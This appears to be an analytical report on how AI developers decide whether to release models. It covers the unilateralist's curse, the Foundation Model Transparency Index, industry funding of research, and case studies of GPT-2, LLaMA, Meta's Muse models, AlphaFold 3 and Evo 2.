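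Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and merging them into joint projects. Mergers would leave even fewer organizations in control of the strongest models, which people who worry about companies' power would dislike. Keeping capabilities secret would help in their model, but they warn that it could make agreements between teams harder to reach. Their model leaves out information about safety, such as the results of risk tests. Sharing such information could help rivals check that everyone is keeping an agreement.

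### How well-meaning deciders can go wrong

A harmful release can happen even when no one is motivated by greed or rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and anyone can act alone. Each person estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Whether a harmful action happens therefore depends on the person who overestimates its value the most.

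If each of N people has a probability q of mistaking a harmful release for a good one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release a model, the chance that at least one does so is 23% with five developers and 92% with 50. This calculation applies well to published weights, because copies stay available even if every other developer thinks the release was a mistake.

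In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy away from public scrutiny. One group that disagreed with the governments was enough to end the secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was right.

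Real AI developers don't fully fit the assumptions. Companies want profit as well as the common good, which makes a harmful release more likely. Their errors are also not independent, since they hire from the same universities and use many of the same tests. If all five deciders always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 5%, but their agreement would be no evidence that a release was safe.

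Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back more than their own judgment suggests. They can share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to the group. In their model, a majority vote among five independent deciders who each err 5% of the time is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the risks. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on guidelines.

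If only organizations able to build a frontier model could vote, the vote would exclude those that decided not to build one because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this bias and also mention the case for giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If a good release needs approval from five independent reviewers, and each wrongly refuses 5% of the time, they will block it 23% of the time. A system that requires a company, a government agency and several outside experts to agree could therefore block many useful models.

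Another objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this argument and notes that people often invoke the curse to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also think the curse may be a bigger problem in science than it once was, because scientists now win prizes for being original and first.

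The unilateralist's curse gives some support to leaving release decisions with a few companies, because fewer deciders means fewer chances for one of them to misjudge. Universities with their own frontier models would add more deciders. But the company that releases first still sets the level of risk for everyone, and the curse is no reason to prefer companies over any other small group.

### What companies disclose

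Companies following their own interests would disclose what attracts customers or protects them in court, and withhold what helps rivals or people who might sue. The best evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers, mostly from universities, score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

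The fall in scores exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers rewrote most of the 100 indicators and made several stricter. Only 9 stayed the same and 55 were new. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). For six companies that didn't submit one, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers searched public documents instead and could have missed information.

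Some of the fall does reflect companies disclosing less, though. AI21 Labs published the compute, energy use and emissions of its model's training in 2024 but not in 2025. Score changes also varied widely between companies that faced the same new questions. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6, and IBM and Writer improved.

What companies chose to disclose in 2025 is more informative than the average, because it doesn't depend on comparing two versions of the index.

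| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests done before release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| The cost of building the model | 2 |
| How far the training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |

This is close to what we would expect if companies acted in their own interest. Good capability results help sell a model, and terms of use can help a company defend itself in court. Overlap between the training data and the test questions would make high scores less impressive, and no company disclosed it.

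Companies clearly have a choice about how much to disclose. IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own priorities explain much of the variation. IBM may also have had less to lose from disclosure. It sells mainly to businesses, and it estimated the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, so a rival at the frontier would learn little from its methods. The developers of the models that probably used the most compute disclosed the least about their compute use.

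Companies that published a model's weights weren't always open about the rest of the model. The five companies with open-weight models scored higher on the index, on average, than the other eight, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored in the bottom half. The index leaves out universities and non-profit developers, so it can't show whether they would be more open than companies under the same conditions.

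Developers now share their training code less often. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as with none. In 2025, developers withheld it for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for 4, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies built nearly all of the 95, so the 2025 figures don't show whether academics would have shared their code.

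Companies have also become more reluctant to publish research. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reports that when companies hired leading academics before ChatGPT, the general understanding was that they could keep publishing, but publication fell as competition grew. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a broad fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, which was especially steep at Google DeepMind. They mention two possible reasons, competition and DeepMind's shift from pure research to building the Gemini models. Both are consistent with the race model, in which a stronger rival makes each team give up more for speed.

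### What companies and academics study

Incentives may also affect which dangers people investigate. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five leading AI companies and six US universities. They used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of each paper's authors.

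Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. Companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Academics did most of the work on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats people differently by race or income.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on risks that appear once people use a model in real life. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers covered them.

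| Topic | Academic papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |

Academics wrote a little over twice as many papers as companies overall, but nearly six times as many on medical uses. Companies almost matched them on false statements and coding errors. Paying customers notice these faults quickly, so it makes sense that companies would study them. A company has less reason to publish on models that flatter users too much, because such a model may do harm while keeping its users as customers.

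The numbers are small, and the search looked only for particular words in titles and abstracts. It also excluded system cards and could not include unpublished work, so it is better evidence of what companies publish than of what they know. Strauss and colleagues think money is only part of the explanation. Many researchers at these companies worry about catastrophes caused by very capable models, which makes alignment and testing look more urgent than bias or addiction.

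The gap between 4% and 6% is too small to show that academics choose to study what companies neglect. A lack of data may explain why neither group does more. Companies have records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, but publishing them could lead to lawsuits. Academics would gain credit for publishing findings from these records but mostly don't have access to them. Strauss and colleagues propose giving accredited researchers access to privacy-protected samples and legally protecting both the researchers and the companies.

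### Who pays for academic research

If academics depended on company money, they could hardly check companies' decisions independently. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which in 1954 promised to cooperate with public health experts and set up a committee to fund research. By 1986 the committee's successor had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the industry cited the funding in court as proof of its social responsibility.

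Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding distorts research, whatever the companies intend. They don't claim that the companies intend to corrupt it. The tobacco industry's motives came out only when lawsuits revealed internal documents, and Abdalla and Abdalla have no comparable evidence about technology companies. One example of the close ties between companies and researchers is that from 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at the NeurIPS conference had an organizer with a current or recent affiliation to a large technology company. This doesn't show that the organizers chose different speakers or topics because of those ties.

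Relatively few AI papers report direct funding from companies. For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch and colleagues checked the funding statements of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Of the papers from 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10%, while public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022.

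However, about 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company money may have led to more citations by paying for experiments that others can't afford, or companies may pick the best researchers. The figures also rely on funding statements, which miss money that researchers don't mention.

Research on social media, a neighbouring field, gives a clearer idea of how many industry ties papers might leave out. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers from leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature*. They looked for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or written papers with their staff. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned any. Of the papers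 that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

The ties were also concentrated among prominent people. Only 21% of authors had one, but almost everyone with six or more papers in these journals did. About a third of the academic editors who handled the papers also had one. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

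Papers with company ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation and less common in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users rather than their own products. It doesn't prove that companies influenced the research, since they may support researchers who already work on those topics. The definition of a tie is also broad, and includes having written a paper on an unrelated subject with a Microsoft employee three years earlier.

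Scientists who study social media or closed AI models often need a company's permission to get the data. Abdalla and Abdalla favour ending or sharply reducing financial ties between companies and academics. Most researchers who publish at AI conferences could probably manage this, as companies fund only about a tenth of the papers. But researchers who study a closed frontier model would still need the company's permission to use it, even if they never took its money.

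## GPT-2 and LLaMA: early releases that put researchers first

OpenAI in 2019 and Meta in 2023 each tried to let researchers study a language model without releasing it to the public. OpenAI shared the full version of GPT-2 with a few universities and published it about six months later. Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

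OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a given opening for a page or more, though users often needed a few tries to get a good result. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced on 14 February that the company would withhold the full model because people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but not the training data or training code.

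A non-profit controlled OpenAI, which set up a for-profit arm in March 2019. This may be why ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) described OpenAI as a non-profit, while MIT Technology Review called it a for-profit lab the same year.

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy publicly after six months, and did not commit to any further release. It adopted its plan for a staged release in May.

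| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two largest versions with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the process. Four academic partners got the model under a non-commercial agreement, used it through a secure interface, or both. Cornell studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's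 text after fine-tuning.

The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI had already released the 774-million version, and it gave the small increase from that version's score as a reason for releasing the full model.

The other findings were less reassuring. Middlebury's team fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and the model produced propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detection program was right about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had written in August that a useful detector would probably need accuracy of 99.9% or better. If a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts and the program classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 95 of the machine's posts but also flag 495 that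 people wrote, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

OpenAI watched forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and no actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of the talk, which had declined by mid-May. They warned that they could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing.

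### Precaution or publicity

According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The online magazine The Gradient published an essay on each side. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accused OpenAI of ending "its love affair with open source". *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

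A company that wanted only publicity had little reason to spend months negotiating with universities, or to publish findings that made its model look easy to misuse, as OpenAI did. The delay did bring OpenAI attention, though, and its February post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Researchers at the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI also held back the larger versions of their text generator, GROVER, and gave other researchers early access, much as OpenAI had done. But they argued that releasing large models helps defenders, because a model can learn to recognize its own output.

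The restrictions harmed science, though it is hard to measure how much. For most of 2019, researchers outside the partnerships could not check OpenAI's claims about its best model unless they built one like it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that private sharing could put researchers with little compute at a disadvantage. Still, anyone could study the smaller versions, and the last restriction ended after nine months.

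It is also unclear how much the delay achieved. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a copy and decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. If their release was a mistake, it is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because Leahy's restraint made little difference once they had published.

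OpenAI found no misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. The second explanation looks more likely, because the 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing and OpenAI had seen no harm from it after more than two months. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was completing the staged release partly to give the field a full test case. For its next model, GPT-3, it sold access through an API and did not release the weights.

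### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. It described the release as "further democratizing access" to AI research and approved researchers case by case, according to CyberScoop. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reported that Meta hoped researchers would make such models more robust and reduce their bias, toxicity and misinformation. Approved researchers received the weights themselves, so they could fine-tune the model and study its internal workings.

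On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to LLaMA's weights on the forum 4chan. *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, published in Computing, called it the first public leak of a major technology company's confidential AI model. Someone also asked Meta, on its GitHub page, to add the download link next to the official application form. The leaked copy reportedly contained a code identifying the leaker, but Analytics India Magazine found the files still available days later.

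Observers disagreed about the likely harm. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that earlier open models had done much more good than harm. Neither claim was based on measurements of LLaMA's own effects.

The leak also put researchers who followed Meta's rules at a disadvantage, since anyone willing to ignore the licence could download LLaMA and alter it. A Stanford team had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, but it held back the weights of the resulting model, Alpaca, while it talked to Meta about releasing them.

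### Revocable and irrevocable access

A developer can end a user's access through an API, leaving them with nothing to run, but it cannot revoke access to a downloaded copy, whatever the licence forbids.

The difference matters most when a developer approves many people, because one leak is enough to make the weights public, as one mistaken developer is in the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each approved user independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights. With four partners, as OpenAI had, the chance of at least one leak is 0.4%. With 1,000 approved researchers, it is 63%. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that each added partner makes a premature release more likely.

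An approved API user can also break the rules, for example by sharing a password with 4chan. The developer can then close the account, which limits strangers' access to a few hours or days. They keep the text they produced but can't produce more. If someone leaks the weights, everyone gains permanent access. Identifying the leaker may deter the next one but doesn't recover the copies.

Meta had a scientific reason for sharing LLaMA's weights with approved researchers, since an API would have given them less to work with, but this made the arrangement's safety depend on the least reliable person Meta approved.

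### Academic access as a middle course

Giving a model to academics first looks like a sensible compromise between releasing and withholding it. Academics have the skills to find problems, gain credit for publishing them and risk their reputations if they break an agreement. The public benefits from some independent scrutiny of the model before it is widely available. Google DeepMind later used a similar argument for limiting access to the weights of AlphaFold 3, a biology model, to academic users.

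The GPT-2 release partly supports this argument. No partner is known to have leaked the model, and the Cornell results influenced OpenAI's decision. But the partners could only advise OpenAI, which chose them and decided what to do with their findings. OpenAI went ahead with the release after Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt the model. That may have been reasonable, given that similar models were already available.

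LLaMA shows that limiting access to academics does not by itself make a release safe. Meta's vetting may have worked for nearly everyone it approved. OpenAI had the advantage of few partnerships, and it could have cut off partners who used only the secure interface. Solaiman later wrote that serious research on a system's effects on society usually takes weeks, months or even years. Meta's restrictions on LLaMA held for about a week, which left almost no time for such research.

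A small group of partners leaves out most of the people who might find a problem. A developer could approve many more researchers at lower risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and offering tools to inspect and fine-tune the model there.

### Meta's changing policy on openness

Despite the leak, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. It has changed its release policy several times since then.

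| Date | Meta's decision |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA's weights go to approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Anyone who accepts the licence can download Llama 2 |
| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says it will be careful about what it opens |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark launches without open weights |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a small model, launches with open weights |
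| October 2026 | Muse Wonder stays closed; Muse Spark Open follows with open weights |

Supporting research is a good explanation for Meta's decision to share the original LLaMA's weights with researchers, who needed them for some of the work Meta hoped they would do. It explains Llama 2 less well, because Meta could have let every scientist use that model without allowing businesses to build products on it. Commercial strategy fits better, since Meta had few sales to lose and could gain if other companies built on its technology. The leak of the original LLaMA had made it pointless to keep guarding that model, but it gave Meta no reason to publish a new one.

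Meta's return to closed models came with a safety reason and a commercial one. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that new safety risks required care in choosing which capabilities to open, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan, 2026). By then Llama had also disappointed Silicon Valley. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes how Meta then changed course and hired a new team of researchers.

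In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. The same day, Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that a few institutions should not control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that a balance of power was the foundation of safety. He also called for the US to lower barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

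When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The following month it launched Muse Wonder, a closed model meant to compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

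Days after Muse Wonder came out, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model had extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks it is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2, already a generation old. He ranks it behind two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out in July and August.

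Safety and commercial strategy would both lead Meta to open this model and keep Muse Wonder closed. Releasing a model weaker than those already available for download adds little danger and gives up little that Meta could sell. Competition with China explains why Meta wanted a strong American open model, but not why it opened this one instead of Muse Wonder, which is stronger.

The licence gives a better clue than the timing. Lambert notes that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy Muse Spark Open in products. This protects Meta's income but does nothing to stop a criminal. The licence's conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers may freely use those outputs to train other models. Zuckerberg had defended that practice, known as distillation, in August. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes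 an open-source approach on AI*, quotes him as saying "you can learn from anything you can observe".

Meta may still have had a safety reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed. The best evidence would be a test in which Muse Wonder failed the thresholds that Muse Spark Open passed. A general policy of closing the most advanced model, whatever its test results, would be weaker evidence, because a company would also adopt that policy to protect its sales.

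## AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2: biology models from a company and a research institute

AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 are leading biology models, but they are not frontier models because they handle only biological molecules. Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* in May 2024 but let outsiders use it only through a website. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organization in Palo Alto, California, released Evo 2 in February 2025 with its weights, code and training data. Both developers wanted scientists to use their work, but DeepMind also had a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, that hoped to make money by designing drugs with AlphaFold 3.

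### Predicting shapes and writing DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. More than 3 million researchers have used the free database of its predictions, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026).

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. It starts from randomly placed atoms and adjusts them in steps until they form a likely structure, which can show a chemist where a possible drug would attach. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, tested it on 428 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. AlphaFold 3 easily beat the standard programs, even though they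 received information from the real structures and it did not. It still sometimes gets the mirror-image form of a molecule wrong, predicts structure where a protein has none, and shows moving molecules in a single fixed pose.

Evo 2 works on DNA, which stores genetic information in a sequence of four chemical letters. It learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter, much as GPT-2 learned to predict the next word. A mutation is more likely to be harmful if Evo 2 gives the mutated sequence a much lower probability than the original. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

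Evo 2 can also write new DNA. Researchers used Evo models to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026). Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

Many biologists expected DeepMind to share AlphaFold 3's code because it had shared AlphaFold 2's. Abramson and colleagues themselves note that the earlier release had benefited research, since scientists found almost immediately that simple changes to AlphaFold 2's input let it predict how proteins bind to each other. Two close copies, OpenFold and Uni-Fold, followed about a year later, according to *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022). Researchers could retrain OpenFold to study how such models learn, and they found that even a version trained only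 on helices, one common protein shape, could roughly predict sheets, another common shape.

For AlphaFold 3, DeepMind published only pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a programmer has to turn into working software. Outsiders could run the model on DeepMind's server for non-commercial work, at first no more than ten times a day. They had to pick small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not use the model on a new drug. The biotechnology outlet GEN reported that Isomorphic, meanwhile, was using the model to design drugs, alone and with pharmaceutical companies.

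DeepMind was open about its commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president, said the company wanted to help scientists while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The quotation appears in *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an Undark essay by Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who had signed a protest letter to *Nature*.

Ten scientists wrote that letter, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by the end of May. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, accepted that companies may profit from their inventions but objected to their gaining the prestige of a scientific paper for results that nobody else could reproduce. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. He told the editors that publishing without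 code would be a mistake, and they did not let him review the revised version.

The server's limit of ten requests a day made some results practically impossible to check. To test AlphaFold 3 on antibodies, for example, DeepMind ran it from 1,000 random starting points for each of 71 groups of molecules. If each request covered one starting point, an outsider would have needed more than 19 years to repeat the test.

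*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes lets authors withhold code, and that it considers biosecurity and other ethical issues in deciding. It then asks for a substitute such as pseudocode, she told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*). An editorial on 22 May added that private money pays for most of the world's research, much of which never goes through peer review, so journals should encourage companies to submit their work. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who helped create OpenFold, saw a double standard, because *Nature* expects academics to provide their code.

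*Nature*'s aim was reasonable, because other scientists learn much more from a detailed paper with pseudocode than from a press release. But it could have asked DeepMind to give the reviewers confidential access to the program. This would have protected Isomorphic's business and still let the reviewers check the main claims independently before publication.

Biosecurity is a weak explanation for the missing code. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that DeepMind and Isomorphic had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risks. Johnson found no statement in which DeepMind gave biosecurity as its reason. He also pointed to AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model that predicts which mutations cause disease. DeepMind published AlphaMissense's code in 2023 and withheld only parts of the model that could have had unsafe uses.

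### The release of the code and the open copies

When the letter had more than 500 signatures, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months. They released it on 11 November 2024. The timing suggests that the protest changed their plans or at least sped them up, though they may have intended to release it anyway.

Anyone could download AlphaFold 3's code under a non-commercial licence, but to get the weights, researchers had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, according to a mailing-list post by Goddard (2024), *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. Some headlines called the release "open source", while *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as "inference code", which runs a finished model.

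Outsiders sometimes need more than the finished model to check a result. DeepMind tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 structures with small molecules, all dated 2021 or later. The main version had trained on structures released up to September 2021, so its training data might have included some of the answers. DeepMind therefore used a separate version for this test, trained on nothing released after September 2019. To repeat the test properly, outsiders need that version or the code to train one.

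Other groups were already building their own versions. On 20 November, nine days after DeepMind's release, a team at MIT posted a paper on Boltz-1, a fully open-source equivalent. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) credits the AlphaFold 3 episode with spurring Boltz-1's development. The team can hardly have done the work that quickly, so it probably relied on the published description. Wankowicz and colleagues had predicted that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and they seem to have been right.

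ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built another version, Protenix, which Drug Discovery Online (2025) lists alongside the academic ones. A consortium led by AlQuraishi launched OpenFold3 in October 2025. Companies may use it to develop drugs, a use that AlphaFold 3's terms forbid, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The OpenFold Consortium released its training data in 2026 and said the model was competitive on most tasks but that antibodies were its main weakness.

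AlphaFold 3 still predicts structures better than the Boltz models, but the newer Boltz-2 can also estimate how tightly a drug will bind to a protein. Withholding AlphaFold 3's code gave Isomorphic a head start of about six months over the first open equivalent and led several teams to spend months rebuilding the model.

### Isomorphic's private model

In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a stronger system, IsoDDE, and kept it for itself and its partners. IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the proteins and small molecules that least resembled its training data. On antibodies it made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and almost 20 times as often as Boltz-2. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called IsoDDE "a major advance" but said that outsiders knew nothing of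 the details.

Isomorphic published a 27-page report with few clues to its methods, and the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said it had no plans to reveal them. Outside scientists are not sure whether IsoDDE's advantage comes from private data. Diego del Alamo, of the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had tried to get access to other companies' unpublished structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was still making progress with public data. If he is right, academics may eventually catch up by finding better methods, which would be much easier than replacing thousands of structures that drug companies keep secret.

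Isomorphic announced IsoDDE on its own website, which was consistent with what the protesters had asked of companies in 2024. Wankowicz and colleagues had written that AlphaFold 3's level of disclosure would suit an announcement on a company website. Journals with strict rules can deny scientific prestige to companies that keep their methods secret, but they can't make companies share their models. It is unclear whether the dispute made Isomorphic more secretive. The company had strong commercial reasons for secrecy in any case, including potentially lucrative deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis. In May 2026 it raised another $2.1 billion, partly to develop IsoDDE.

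### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Arc built Evo 2 with Nvidia and scientists from Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco. Training took several months on more than 2,000 H100 chips, over five times as many as Harvard bought in 2023. Few universities could have paid for the training on their own.

By March 2026, researchers had downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face and the training data more than 48,000 times. One group used Evo 2 to make a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. User feedback also helped the developers improve Evo 2, according to Stanford University's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* (2025).

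Outsiders also found weaknesses in Evo 2. *Beyond the Black Box* compared several programs on 39 mutations in a gene linked to blood-vessel disease. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Evo 2 scored 0.71 and DeepMind's AlphaMissense scored 0.94. The test was small and covered only one gene, but the result is useful to a doctor who might otherwise rely on Evo 2 because it did well on BRCA1.

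Before training Evo 2, the developers removed data on viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the lead scientists, told The New York Times (2026). Arc's tests showed that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. When testers tried to get it to produce proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

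Every copy of Evo 2 has this gap, which makes the model less useful to a scientist who wants to understand mutations in a human virus. DeepMind was able to put a filter on its server instead. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the server blocks structure predictions for certain viral proteins.

Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the exclusion commendable but warned that people could partly undo it, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. It is also hard to know how much data to exclude because researchers don't yet understand how training data translates into what a model can do, as Allison Berke of the research organization RAND explains in the magazine's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*

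No regulator required Arc to exclude anything, and Hanke told The New York Times that developers get no guidance on what to exclude. The developers of Protein Set Transformer, a model for studying viruses, decided differently from Arc and kept some human viruses in its training data. They judged the risk to be low, partly because these made up only 0.2% of the viruses in the data. Both decisions may have been sound, but each team decided alone, and the unilateralist's curse applies to research institutes as much as to companies.

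### Reproducibility and security

The argument from reproducibility is strongest when a developer presents its results as science, because other scientists will build on them. Reproducibility does not always require open weights. Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* examines the model's performance in a 2024 contest on unpublished protein structures, when outsiders could use the model only through the server. The test of Evo 2 on the blood-vessel gene used a copy hosted by Nvidia, not a downloaded one.

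A server can therefore allow independent checks if users can run enough predictions on inputs they choose. In May 2024, AlphaFold 3's server allowed too few predictions and restricted which inputs users could choose. Other work, such as examining why a model fails, requires the weights or the training data.

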